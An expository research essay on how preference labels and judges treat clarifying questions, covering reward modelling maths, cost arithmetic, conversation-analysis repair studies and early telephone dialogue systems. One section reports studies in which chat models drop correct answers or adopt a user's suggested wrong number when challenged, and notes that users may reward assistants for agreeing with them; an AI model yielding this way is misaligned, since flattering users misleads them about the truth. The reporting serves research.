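# Do whole-dialogue preference labels reward clarifying questions or punish them?

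## What a preference label sees, and when a question is worth its cost

An assistant asks a clarifying question, before or instead of answering, to find out which of several things the user means. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT can ask such questions, but they often guess instead, perhaps partly because of how developers train them. People or other language models choose the better of two replies or two conversations, and training makes the assistant more likely to respond like the chosen one. So an assistant's readiness to ask depends on how those judges rate clarifying questions, which depends on what they know when they judge.

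Suppose a user asks, "How many medals did the US win in 2016?" American athletes won 121 medals at the Rio Olympics that summer, 46 of them gold. The wording does not settle the user's intent, meaning what they want from the request. One assistant replies that the US won 121 medals. Another asks whether the user wants all the medals or only the golds. If the user wanted the total, the first reply saved a turn. If the user was settling an argument about golds, the first reply is wrong but looks right, and the user may not notice.

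### How a choice between two replies trains an assistant

Preference data consists of pairs of replies to the same prompt, with a mark on the one a judge liked better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI collected this data for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. A team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine replies to each prompt, and the developers split each ranking into pairs. Some later interfaces let the judge record how much better one reply is, but according to Lambert's course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, almost everyone reduces the comparison to "chosen" and "rejected" for training.

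To turn such choices into numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Each reply y to a prompt x has a hidden score R(x, y), and the chance that a judge prefers one reply to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

Pr(y₁ beats y₂) = exp R(x, y₁) / [exp R(x, y₁) + exp R(x, y₂)] = σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring reply a 73% chance of being preferred. A reward model is a language model fitted to these choices so that its scores predict which reply people would prefer. The policy is the assistant, viewed as a rule for choosing its next turn. Developers train it to produce replies that score well, with a penalty that limits how far it drifts from the starting model.

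Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, adjusts the assistant directly so as to minimise, over all the pairs of a chosen reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻,

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

where π is the probability that the assistant in training gives to a reply, π₀ is the probability under the starting model, and β sets how tightly training holds to that start. In words, each update makes the chosen reply more likely and the rejected one less likely, and it pushes hardest on the pairs that the assistant currently has in the wrong order.

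A mild majority among the judges can have a large effect. If they choose the guess over the question in 70 comparisons out of 100, the Bradley–Terry gap between the two is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The policy that best satisfies the penalised objective multiplies the starting odds of asking rather than guessing by exp(−0.85/β), where β is the weight on the penalty. Those odds fall by a factor of 2.3 when β is 1, and by a factor of about 4,800 when β is 0.1. In the second case, an assistant at the optimum would hardly ever ask the question, even though the judges preferred it in 30% of comparisons. A training run may not reach that optimum.

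### Three kinds of label and two kinds of judge

Most preference data consists of next-turn labels, where a judge compares two candidate replies to the conversation so far without seeing what follows. For the medal request, the judge chooses between a number and a question that hasn't yet given the user anything. In the textbook chapter *Preference Data*, Lambert describes the usual practice as a single label on the last prompt of a conversation. Sometimes judges label every turn, and the conversation continues from the reply they chose. A rejected question is then never answered, so nobody finds out what it would have led to.

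A double-turn label comes one exchange later. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) proposes a scheme in which the judge answers the clarifying question, reads the assistant's next reply, and only then decides which opening was better. The judge who answered "only gold" now compares "121" with "46".

With a whole-dialogue label, the judge gives one verdict or score to a complete conversation, or chooses between two complete conversations. In one, the assistant might ask a clarifying question, the user might reply "gold", and the assistant might then answer 46. In the other, the assistant might answer 121, the user might reply "no, I meant gold", and the assistant might then answer 46. Conversation analysts call the user's correction third-position repair. The judge sees every turn, but a single score doesn't show which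 turns were responsible for it, a problem known as credit assignment.

A judge who has read the whole conversation may still not know what the user wanted. Users who compare two replies to their own prompt know what they meant, and *Users as Annotators* (2025) is about learning from such comparisons. A contractor reading a stranger's prompt has to interpret it. The InstructGPT paper acknowledges that its labelers had not written the prompts, so their interpretation could differ from what the writer meant. OpenAI asked them to infer the intent as best they could and to skip very unclear tasks. Its instructions for the final evaluations listed asking for clarification as helpful behaviour when an instruction is "too confusing".

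Neither rule would apply to the medal request, because it looks clear to anyone who has already settled on a reading. A contractor who has settled on "all medals" has no reason to skip it or to welcome a question about it. Labelers would most obviously prefer a question on the prompts that did look unclear, but the skipping rule removes some of those from the data. Some remained, since the labelers marked 7.9% of the prompts in the reward model's training set as ambiguous.

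A longer transcript can partly make up for a third-party labeler's not knowing what the user meant. Once the user has written "gold", the labeler knows it too. But if the user reads "121", believes it and leaves, the transcript contains no trace of the mistake, and a labeler who scores the whole conversation sees what looks like a short, successful exchange.

### The price of a question and the price of a wrong guess

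In an idealised case, we can use simple arithmetic to work out whether a judge *ought* to prefer the question. Let *p* be the chance that the guess is right, and let *a* be the value of a correct answer to the user. A wrong answer is worth nothing. Let *c* be the time and patience the user spends reading and answering a question, and let *r* be the effort of correcting a wrong guess.

Asking leads to a correct answer at the price of one question, so it is worth a − c. If the user never corrects a wrong guess, guessing is worth pa. Asking is then better when a − c > pa, that is, when

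c < (1 − p)a

If the user always corrects a wrong guess and then gets the same answer that the question would have produced, guessing is worth a − (1 − p)r. Asking is then better when

c < (1 − p)r

In both cases, we weigh the burden of the question against the chance of guessing wrong times the loss from a wrong guess. That loss is the full value of the answer if the user leaves with the wrong number, but only the bother of a correction if the user fixes it. The following values use a = 0.9, r = 0.3 and c = 0.1.

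| Chance that the guess is right | Ask | Guess, user never corrects | Guess, user corrects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

At p = 0.6, asking is better whether or not the user corrects a wrong answer, though only slightly better if the user does. At p = 0.8, asking is better only if the user never corrects. The break-even points are p = 0.89 without correction and p = 0.67 with it, so between those values the right policy depends entirely on whether users correct wrong answers.

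Some users correct a wrong answer and others leave with it. If a share q of those who get a wrong answer correct it, asking wins when c < (1 − p)[(1 − q)a + qr]. At p = 0.8, that means q must be below two thirds. A developer who doesn't know how many users leave quietly with the wrong number can't tell whether the assistant should have asked. If correcting an answer takes the user no more effort than answering a question would have, asking never wins with users who reliably correct wrong answers, however uncertain the guess.

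An assistant is over-complying if it guesses when the inequality favours asking, because it acts on one reading of an unclear request without checking it. It is over-asking if it asks when the inequality does not favour asking. Labels that always favoured asking, or always favoured guessing, would fix one of these faults by causing the other.

The first inequality is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a question as the best outcome the assistant can expect once it has the answer, averaged over the possible answers, minus the best outcome it can expect now. In the medal case that is a − pa, or (1 − p)a, as before. The definition also applies when the assistant has many questions to choose from. In the paper's example, a user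 wants a picture of a family at breakfast, and the assistant could ask about the food or about the wood of the table. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, asking about the wood is probably better. A question has no value if its answer would not change the result, even if the answer removes a lot of uncertainty.

The second inequality has had less attention because most work on clarification assumes the conversation ends once the assistant answers. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with and without later corrections in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Their assistant estimates the value of asking and the value of acting, subtracts a penalty for the messages involved, and chooses the option with the higher result. They tested it on ambiguous factual questions, with a language model playing the user. In one version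 the first answer ended the conversation, and in the other the simulated user could correct it. When corrections were possible, their method asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total, including corrections. Every other method they compared using the same small model asked more questions and needed more clarifications in total. The simulated user reliably corrected wrong answers, which made guessing less risky.

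The cost c is the least well-founded number here. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues base it on length. A message within a word budget has a cost of zero, and beyond the budget the cost rises linearly, reaching 1, the value of a perfect answer, at twice the budget. Other ways of setting c would change which questions are worth asking. The choice matters in practice, since *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) found models that settled on the right intent fairly often but still scored badly once the benchmark penalized turns. Asking better questions doesn't have to mean asking more of them. Pranav M R and colleagues trained an assistant to choose its questions and then ran a preregistered study with 76 people, who matched a reference picture better while answering fewer questions and spending less time.

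### Why a judge can reach the opposite verdict

In the earlier case where p = 0.6 and users never make corrections, asking is worth 0.80 and guessing is worth 0.54. We can now give the two replies to a contractor for a next-turn label.

Suppose the contractor also took "medals" to mean all medals. The guess then looks like a correct answer, worth 0.9, while the question at best leads to the same answer less directly, worth 0.8. The guess wins at any value of p, because someone who sees only one reading doesn't take p into account. A second contractor may notice both readings but credit each reply only with what it has delivered so far. The guess then has an expected value of 0.54, while the question has a penalty of 0.1 and no answer yet to offset it, so the guess again wins at any p.

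A third contractor might notice both readings, imagine the user's answer and the reply after it, and choose the question. A judge can therefore reach the right verdict when giving a next-turn label, but only by imagining two turns that are not on the screen. Zhang and colleagues speculated that assistants guess because judges mostly fail to do this and drift towards "complete but presumptuous answers".

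Evidence from language-model judges fits the suspicion. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) had such a judge score replies to underspecified prompts. Replies that asked for clarification averaged 6.94 out of 10, while replies that set out several readings and answered each averaged 8.48. The researchers also found six underspecified cases in WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations, in which one of the systems asked the user to clarify. The reply that asked lost in five of them. The WildBench sample is small, and the replies that averaged 8.48 covered several readings, which makes them stronger competition than a plain guess.

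The same paper also found that, on one dataset, the model judge named a winner in 76% of the pairs on which human annotators sharply disagreed and 73% of those on which they agreed. Reward models' score gaps were also about as wide on the divisive pairs as on the agreed ones. So when people disagree because a request has two readings, the reward is likely to favor one reply as strongly as if they had agreed.

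Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, invented a background for each underspecified query, written as follow-up questions with answers. In one condition, judges compared the same replies with and without this background. When the judges were language models, the preferred system changed in all three pairings, although one had started as a near tie. Gemini-1.5-Flash beat GPT-4o by 53% to 39% when the judges saw only the query, but lost by 46% to 54% when they also saw the background. Human judges favoured the same system either way in all three pairings. They agreed with one another three to five points more often when they saw the background, but the increase was not statistically significant. The study is good evidence that a missing intent can reverse a model judge's verdict, but weaker evidence that it can reverse a person's. It bears on clarifying questions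 only indirectly, because the replies were ordinary answers to the query.

Users know what they meant, but letting them judge can still go wrong if their votes are simply counted. At p = 0.6, six users in ten wanted all the medals and slightly prefer the guess, by 0.9 to 0.8. The other four wanted the golds and strongly prefer the question, by 0.8 to 0. The guess wins 60 to 40, so a reward model fitted to those votes will favour guessing, even though asking is worth far more on average. The binary labels don't record that the question mildly inconvenienced some users while the guess gave others the wrong number.

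Real judges are less consistent than that, which helps the question. Suppose each user's choice follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with these values as the scores. Users for whom the guess was right pick it only 52% of the time, because they prefer it only slightly, and the rest pick it 31% of the time. Overall, the guess gets 44% of the votes, so the question wins. Whether pairwise labels from well-informed users reward asking therefore depends on how reliably people act on small annoyances. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring each opening on the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted, which here is 100% for the question and 60% for the guess. They give ties to the direct answer.

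Another drawback of letting users judge is that they may reward an assistant for agreeing with them. For this reason, Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who wrote a prompt should also label the replies. Someone else would be less open to flattery but would know less about what the user wanted.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The most important assumption is that the assistant makes good use of the answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that asking a question without penalty never lowers the expected result for an ideal assistant, one that picks the best action given what it has learned, as long as the question changes only what the assistant knows. To relax this assumption, let s be the chance that the reply after the user's answer is correct. Asking is then worth sa − c, and when users never correct the assistant, asking beats guessing only if c < (s − p)a.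 With a = 0.9 and c = 0.1, an assistant whose guess is right 80% of the time (p = 0.8) must be right more than 91% of the time after asking for the question to be worthwhile.

In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) fine-tuned two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on conversations about financial tables. Before training, the models almost never asked for clarification when a request was ambiguous. Afterwards, they asked on about 70% of ambiguous turns. But when they asked on those turns, the final answer was right only 28% of the time for one model and 18% for the other. By the formula, with s = 0.28, asking is worthwhile only if a guess would have been right less than 17% of the time.

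Some of those failures happened because the model asked about the wrong thing and the simulated user gave it nothing useful. The percentages come from two small models on one kind of task, and there is no reason to expect the same figures from a large current system. More generally, a judge who reads the whole conversation and sees a question, a clear answer from the user and then a wrong result will rightly mark the conversation down. If training applies that mark to every turn, the assistant learns to ask less, even though its mistake came in the turn after the user's answer.

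The inequalities also assume that a wrong answer is worth zero, but it can be worth less. If a user loses d by acting on a wrong answer, then for users who never correct the assistant, asking is better than guessing when c < (1 − p)(a + d). With p = 0.9, guessing is better under the original numbers, but asking is better by a wide margin if d equals a. The loss d is much larger when an assistant is about to delete files than when it is counting medals, and corrections are little use when the action cannot be undone.

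A model can also answer every reading of a question instead of guessing or asking. "The US won 121 medals, 46 of them gold" covers both readings with a few extra words, and it is better than either reply in the example. When there are few readings and each answer is short, covering them all will often be best, so the model judge in *Diverging Preferences* was not necessarily wrong to give such replies high marks. This approach stops being practical when each reading needs a long piece of work of its own, such as a holiday itinerary or a picture.

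## How people repair misunderstanding, and how chatbots respond to repair

Like the assistant with the medal request, a listener who isn't sure what a speaker meant can ask, or can reply to the most likely interpretation and leave the speaker to object. Conversation analysts study how people handle this in recordings of ordinary talk. They call everything speakers do to fix problems in speaking, hearing or understanding "repair". Their findings help estimate two quantities that the earlier calculation had to assume, which are how much of a burden a question is and how likely someone is to correct a wrong guess.

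### Who points out the trouble, and who fixes it

The standard account comes from Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977). They divide a repair into a trouble source (the talk that causes the problem), an initiation (the signal that something needs fixing) and an outcome. The outcome is usually a solution, but sometimes the attempt fails, as when one speaker in their recordings answers a listener's "Hm?" with "Forget it". Speakers also rework sentences with no audible error, and they leave some obvious errors uncorrected.

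The speaker or a listener can start a repair, and either can complete it. In one recording, Ken asks whether Al is here today and Dan says yes. After two seconds Roger asks, "He is?", and Dan amends his answer to "Well he was." Roger started the repair and Dan completed it, so this is an other-initiated self-repair, where "self" means the person whose talk caused the trouble. In a self-initiated self-repair, that person does both, as when a speaker says "this year, I mean this quarter". In other cases a listener completes the repair. One supplies Mr Watts's first name when the speaker can't recall it, and another, unprompted, replaces a friend's "playing around" with "fooling around".

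An assistant's clarifying question works like Roger's "He is?" The assistant points to trouble in the user's request, and the user fixes it.

Schegloff and colleagues found that self-repair is far more common than repair by the other person, and they described conversation as having a "preference" for it. They use the word for the way people organise turns and sequences, and say explicitly that it does not refer to anyone's motives. Dispreferred moves tend to come late, or after hesitation or preamble, and most of their evidence for the preference is of this kind. Listeners usually wait until the speaker has finished, and often leave a short gap after that, which gives the speaker another chance to fix the problem. When listeners do step in, they mostly just locate the trouble, even if they know the solution. For example, Ken says that someone likes "that waiter over there", Al says "Wait-er?",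 and Ken replies, "Waitress, sorry."

A preference label, by contrast, records which reply a judge thought was better. People could organise their talk around self-repair and still give low marks to an assistant that makes them do it. So these findings help explain how clarification works and the burden it puts on people, but we can't use them to predict how judges will label it.

### Correcting someone who has already replied

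If neither person catches a misunderstanding early, the original speaker can still correct it after the reply, because the reply shows how the other person understood them, often unintentionally. In *Repair after Next Turn*, Schegloff (1992) gives an example from a civil defence headquarters. A press officer asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open. "Most of 'em," he says, and starts pointing. She tells him she means the roads, not the shelters. He says "Oh!" and moves on to the roads. This is called third-position repair because her question is in first position, his reply in second, and her correction in third.

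These corrections have up to four components, in a fixed order. The speaker opens with "no" or "oh". If the other person has just apologised or made an excuse, the speaker may accept it. The speaker then rejects the misreading ("I don't mean X") and finally makes the repair itself, usually with "I mean" followed by a contrast, a rewording, a more specific version or an explanation. The medal user's "no, I meant gold" has only the first and last components. A correction like this reopens the original request for the other person to answer again.

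Schegloff calls this stage the last defence of shared understanding that the structure of conversation provides. In a rarer variant, the person who misunderstood notices the mistake. Marty asks Loes, who keeps the office supplies, whether she has a calendar, and she reaches for the one on her desk. He asks for one that hangs on the wall, and she realises, "Oh, you want one." Schegloff found only a handful of cases like this. After this stage, a misunderstanding comes to light only if the subject happens to matter again. Few last that long in ordinary talk, because people catch most misunderstandings immediately.

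Third-position repair works only if the speaker can tell from the reply that they were misunderstood, and how. The engineer's pointing made this obvious. A user who wanted only gold medals is more likely to notice the problem if the assistant writes "121 medals in total, of all colours" than if it just writes "121". The share of users who correct a wrong guess therefore depends partly on how the assistant words its answer, and a developer can raise that share without making the assistant ask more questions.

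Speakers may also notice a misreading and not correct it openly. On the telephone, Betty asks her sister Ann whether Ann's husband, Bud, hadn't gone golfing after all. Ann thinks the question is about her and complains that she can't go out in a boat for a long time. Betty sympathises, then asks about Bud again as though for the first time, without ever saying "no, I meant Bud". Schegloff remarks that a speaker who doesn't correct a misreading may seem to have endorsed it. Someone labelling a chat transcript could easily assume that a user who only thanked the assistant had endorsed its reading, or mistake a reworded request for a new topic when it was a tactful correction.

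### Three ways to ask, in twelve languages

The early work relied on examples, mostly in English, and gave few counts. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) provided counts in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*. They recorded relaxed conversation among family and friends in 12 languages from eight language families, including Mandarin, Italian, Siwu (spoken in Ghana) and Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 sampled hours, they found 2,053 cases of a listener starting a repair, about one every 1.4 minutes. In 95% of the independent cases, no more than about four minutes had passed since the previous one.

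People who know each other well often ask each other for clarification. The rate at which they ask is not a target for assistants, though, because it leaves out the times when the listener guessed correctly instead of asking.

Three forms of request made up 92% of cases in the average language, and the rest combined them. In an open request, the listener signals a problem without identifying it. In a restricted request, the listener identifies the part that needs fixing. In a restricted offer, the listener proposes an understanding and asks the speaker to confirm it. The last two columns of this table adapt the three forms to the medal request.

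| Form | Example | Mean length in characters | Medal version | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open request | "Huh?" | 3.7 | "Can you clarify?" | The whole request again |
| Restricted request | "Who?" | 10.4 | "Which medals?" | "The golds" |
| Restricted offer | "She had a boy?" | 13.0 | "Do you mean the golds?" | "Yes" |

The speaker has less to say in reply when the listener puts more into the request. An open request typically makes the speaker repeat the whole turn, while the speaker can answer an offer with just "yeah". Dingemanse and colleagues found that answers were longest, relative to the turns they repaired, after open requests and shortest after offers. The pattern did not differ significantly between languages.

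They concluded that people choose the most specific form they can, even though an open request such as "Huh?" would leave the work to the other person. Listeners used open requests mainly when they had probably missed what was said. In the statistical model, a request had a 39% chance of being open in ordinary conditions. This rose to 78% if there had been noise during the original turn, and to 76% if someone had talked over it or the listener had been busy with something else. If a first open request hadn't solved the problem, the next request had only a 17% chance of being open.

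Researchers can't observe what a listener could have asked, so the claim that listeners ask in "the most specific form they can" is an inference from these patterns. Details in the older recordings support it. For example, one listener starts to repeat a word, breaks off, and switches to the more specific "oh you mean like a week from tomorrow".

The repairs were also short. A repair adds two turns, a request and a solution, but the original turn was on average 1.2 times as long as both together (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.47). When the researchers paired repairs with randomly chosen turns instead, the repair was 1.7 times as long as the turn, so people evidently fit the length of a repair to the length of the turn it fixes.

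### A cheap question and a costly one

We can measure the medal request, which is 39 characters long, in the same way. If the assistant asks "All medals or only gold?" and the user types "gold", the exchange takes 28 characters, and the user types four of them. If the assistant asks "Could you clarify what you mean?", the user might type "I want the number of gold medals". That exchange takes 64 characters, and the user types 32.

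A worse problem than length is that people usually respond to an open question like "Huh?" by repeating themselves. Repetition helps if the listener didn't hear, but an assistant has already received every character of the request. If the user sends the medal question again in the same words, it will be just as ambiguous. To give a useful answer, the user has to work out what the assistant found unclear, and someone who thought only of gold medals may have no idea.

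When two people talk, a listener who asks a specific question takes on some of the speaker's effort. This helps the user even more when the listener is an assistant, because the assistant's share takes only a little computing time. The user still has to read the question, though, so a long list of possible interpretations would cancel the benefit.

People usually make offers when they can hear each other and the difficulty is working out which thing someone means. *Mm, Wat?* (Ngo, Rollet and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of 19 pairs of Dutch speakers who described odd geometric objects for their partners to identify. The annotated repairs were 252 restricted offers, 31 restricted requests and 10 open requests. An assistant faced with an unclear request is closer to this situation than to a noisy family dinner, although a game about identifying objects probably encourages offers.

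*Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) reviews earlier work in which untuned language models tended to ask generic questions that missed the source of the trouble, whereas users preferred specific questions that fitted the context. A judge who marks down "Can you clarify?" may therefore be objecting to a poor question rather than to being asked at all. But if most of the questions in a preference dataset are poor, a reward model trained on it would still learn to penalize questions in general.

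To offer an interpretation, the assistant must already have noticed a second reading. If it has, even a wrong offer can be useful. Schegloff and colleagues observed that people freely correct a candidate understanding, typically with "no" and the right version, because the form invites correction. In one of their examples, a listener who wants to know where someone's cousin teaches tries "Where?", then "Columbia?", then "You mean Manhattan?", and is told no, it's a big university. A "no" alone is enough when there are two possible readings, but it rules out only one of ten, so asking "Which medals?" would then be better than making a series of guesses.

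### What carries over to typed chat

Noise and overlapping talk cause many of the open requests in speech, but nobody mishears a typed message. Dingemanse and colleagues classified requests by form, and the same form can serve different purposes. "Who?" may mean that the listener didn't hear the name, or that the name didn't identify anyone. The figure of one repair every 1.4 minutes therefore includes an unknown number of cases in which the listener didn't hear the words, so it doesn't measure how often people find each other ambiguous.

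Length is also a poor measure of how much a repair burdens the user in a chat window. A spoken "Who?" takes a fraction of a second, and the answer follows almost at once. In chat, the user has to read the question, type an answer and wait for the next reply, and may have switched to another task in the meantime. Each extra turn adds a fixed burden, however short the question is. Our 28-character repair could easily take the user more time and effort than the original 39-character request did.

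Chat also changes the opportunities for self-repair. In spoken conversation, listeners leave a short gap in which speakers can correct themselves. An assistant that starts replying as soon as the user presses send leaves no such gap, but users can rewrite a message before sending it. Goddard and Gillespie (2025), in *Conversational repairs on Reddit*, mention a study by Meredith and Stokoe of this kind of editing in Facebook chat. They also mention Mostovaia's finding that people in German WhatsApp conversations ask for repair in much the same ways as they do face to face.

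Their own study covered 3,750 public Reddit posts and the comments below them, 157,667 turns in total, from 25 English-language communities. They coded part of this by hand and trained a classifier to find requests for repair in the rest. At least one request appeared in 58% of the discussions. The hand-coded part contained 189 restricted offers, 158 restricted requests and only 8 open requests. We would expect open requests like "Huh?" to be rare in writing if people mainly use them when they didn't hear something.

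Many of these repairs never reached a solution. According to the classifier, 45% of requests received no reply from anyone. In the hand-coded part, only 66 requests (19%) went without a solution, which suggests that the classifier, the sample or both make a large difference. The definition of a request was also broad enough to include "But why can't you?", and requests were by far the most frequent, at 34% of turns, in a community where users interview well-known people. Some of the "repairs" are probably ordinary follow-up questions.

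Goddard and Gillespie think the replies are missing mainly because Reddit threads are short. About 62% of them have three turns or fewer, and a request in the last comment of a thread has no reply by definition. Strangers on a public forum also have little obligation to answer each other. Someone who has asked an assistant for help has a stronger reason to answer its question, so we shouldn't expect 45% of chat users to leave it unanswered.

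Some users may still leave without answering, which the earlier arithmetic ignored by assuming that every question gets an answer. Suppose a guess would be right 60% of the time and users never correct a wrong one. With the same values as before, asking stops being worthwhile once about 29% of users leave without answering. If the guess would be right 80% of the time, the limit is about 9%. A question that is easy to answer also helps here, because a user who only has to type "gold" is less likely to give up.

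A little direct evidence comes from older chatbots. Goddard and Gillespie cite an experiment by Ashktorab and colleagues in which people preferred a banking chatbot that responded to a misunderstanding with a restricted offer, giving them possible meanings to choose from. They also cite Dippold, who found that users of a task chatbot usually rephrased their request when it failed, although restating their aim worked better.

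### When the user challenges the answer

Human listeners can risk guessing what a speaker means because they can correct a wrong guess through repair. Dingemanse and Enfield (2024), in *Interactive repair and the foundations of language*, call repair an "always-available fallback option". With a chat assistant, this option is available only if the assistant responds sensibly when the user objects.

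Lachenmaier and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Phi-4, Mistral-7B and a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek. They gave each model 2,511 ordinary maths problems and 2,600 that have no answer. In one of the unanswerable problems, Faye lays out her crayons in 16 rows of minus six, and the model has to say how many she has. Whatever the model replied, a scripted user then challenged it in one of three ways. The user asked "Are you sure?", repeated the model's answer and asked if the model was sure it was correct, or asked "Shouldn't it be 36?" The number was always 36, chosen because it was not the answer to any of the problems.

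Before any challenge, the models got 85% to 98% of the ordinary problems right. On the problems without an answer, a reply counted as correct only if the model declined to give a number, and all five models did so less than half the time. The following table shows how the models responded when challenged, with ranges across the different challenges.

| Model | Declined to answer an unanswerable problem | Kept a right answer when challenged (ordinary problems) | Kept a wrong answer when challenged (unanswerable problems) |
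|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41% | 99% to 100% | 73% to 77% |
| Phi-4 | 45% | 97% to 100% | 77% to 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 98% | 43% to 48% |
| DeepSeek | 18% | 57% to 69% | 44% to 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 63% to 92% | about 40% (first two challenges) |

GPT-4o and Phi-4 held on to both right and wrong answers, and corrected a wrong one in only about 5% to 10% of cases. DeepSeek's model changed its answers far more readily, but it also abandoned between 31% and 43% of its right answers to ordinary problems. Claude was best at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. It kept nearly all its right answers to ordinary problems, and after the first two challenges it withdrew between 34% and 46% of its wrong answers to unanswerable ones.

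That ability largely disappeared when the user suggested a number. After "Shouldn't it be 36?", Claude corrected only 13% of its wrong answers to unanswerable problems and replaced 39% with a new wrong answer. Phi-4 gave up 23% of its correct refusals, though it had rarely given one up under the first two challenges. Only GPT-4o was no more likely to answer 36 after the suggestion than without it, because it tended to keep its original answers.

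The scoring makes the models' first replies look somewhat worse than they were. A reply that gave a number but pointed out the problem still counted as wrong. An automatic classifier found that between 42% (Phi-4) and 70% (Claude) of the wrong answers were of this kind. That means about 18% of Claude's replies to unanswerable problems, and about 38% of DeepSeek's, gave a number with no warning. These figures are rough, because the classifier was right only three times in four. A user who reads "this can't be right, but the calculation gives −96" can start a repair much more easily than one who reads only "−96".

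All five models are now old, and current ones may behave differently. A bigger limitation for our purposes is that the scripted users never gave the models new, true information. The researchers call the users' challenges third-position repair, but in Schegloff's examples the speaker goes back to the original turn and says what it meant. "No, I meant gold" gives the assistant the missing information, so it should be much easier to act on than "Are you sure?", which only casts doubt on the reply. The study therefore covers users who suspect that something is wrong but can't say what, and users who are wrong themselves, but it doesn't measure how often a clear correction succeeds.

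Other work suggests that even clear corrections can fail. Lachenmaier and colleagues cite Balaraman and colleagues (2023), who found that GPT models often didn't properly incorporate corrections such as "that's not what I meant". *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (Bensen, 2026) summarises experiments by Laban and colleagues (2025), in which models given a request in instalments tended not to recover after adopting a wrong assumption.

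Guessing and waiting for a correction works well only if the assistant acts on the correction. Otherwise the user has spent time on both the wrong answer and the correction, and still doesn't have what they wanted. In the earlier arithmetic, a guess with an 80% chance of being right was better than a question when users corrected every mistake and every correction worked. If more than about 22% of the corrections fail, asking is better.

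But this argument assumes that the assistant makes good use of the answer to its question, and the small models that Su and Healey trained mostly did not. If an assistant mishandles answers and corrections equally often, its unreliability is a reason to guess rather than ask, because asking always requires it to handle the user's next message well, while guessing requires this only when the guess is wrong. The case for asking therefore depends on models following an answer to a question more reliably than they abandon a reading they have already acted on. The results of Laban and colleagues suggest that they do. A direct test would give the same model the same ambiguous requests twice, supplying the missing detail once as an answer to a question and once as a correction to a wrong guess.

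## Spoken dialogue systems trained on satisfaction with the whole call

Around 2000, researchers at AT&T Labs in New Jersey built telephone systems that learned how to talk to callers from the outcomes of whole calls. Volunteers called with an assigned task and rated the call afterwards. These were among the first systems to learn from people who had taken part in the whole conversation and knew what they were supposed to get from it. Speech recognition was poor, so the designers mainly had to decide when the system should check what it had heard, as in "Did you say you are interested in Lambertville?"

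Danieli and Gerbino had earlier compared two train timetable systems that differed in how they checked what they had heard. When a caller asked to go from Torino to Milano, both could mishear the departure city. The first system asked, "Do you want to go from Trento to Milano? Yes or No?" The second included the city it had heard in its next question, "At which time do you want to leave from Merano to Milano?", and left the caller to correct it. The first system completed more tasks and needed fewer repairs, but its calls were about twice as long. Danieli and Gerbino couldn't tell whether those advantages mattered more than the longer calls.

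### Predicting satisfaction from the record of a call

Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed using callers' ratings to decide. Their formula predicts satisfaction from task success minus the costs of the dialogue:

Performance = α N(κ) − Σᵢ wᵢ N(cᵢ)

Here κ measures how often the system ended up with the right details, corrected for chance. If P(A) is the share it got right and P(E) is the share expected by chance, then κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)). Each cᵢ is a quantity that counts against the system, such as the number of turns, the elapsed time or the number of repair turns. N subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, so seconds and turns are on the same scale. The weights α and wᵢ come from a linear regression on callers' satisfaction ratings. Once fitted, the formula can score new calls without more ratings, much as a reward model does today.

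Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data for 16 callers. The regression gave task success a weight of 0.40 and repair turns a weight of 0.78, so the system that confirmed explicitly scored −0.44 and the other system 0.44, although the first was better at getting the details right. The way they counted repairs contributed to this result. In the sample call, the caller says that Trento is wrong, and almost everything after that until both cities are settled counts as repair, including the system's question "Where do you want to leave from?" A question that fixes a mistake therefore counts against the system, and only a rise in κ, the measure of task success, can offset that.

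Walker (2000), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, fitted the formula to real calls. The system, ELVIS, read people their email over the phone. After each of 219 calls, the 73 callers answered a survey, which gave a satisfaction score between 8 and 40. The fitted formula, with every measure normalised, was:

Performance = 0.27 completion + 0.54 recognition − 0.09 interruptions + 0.15 rejections

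Completion is whether the caller reported finishing the task, and recognition is how well the system understood the caller's speech. An interruption is the caller talking over the system, and a rejection is a prompt such as "I'm sorry I didn't understand you". Both are measured as shares of the utterances in the call. The formula accounted for 39% of the variation in satisfaction. It leaves out the number of turns and the elapsed time because they added too little to the prediction.

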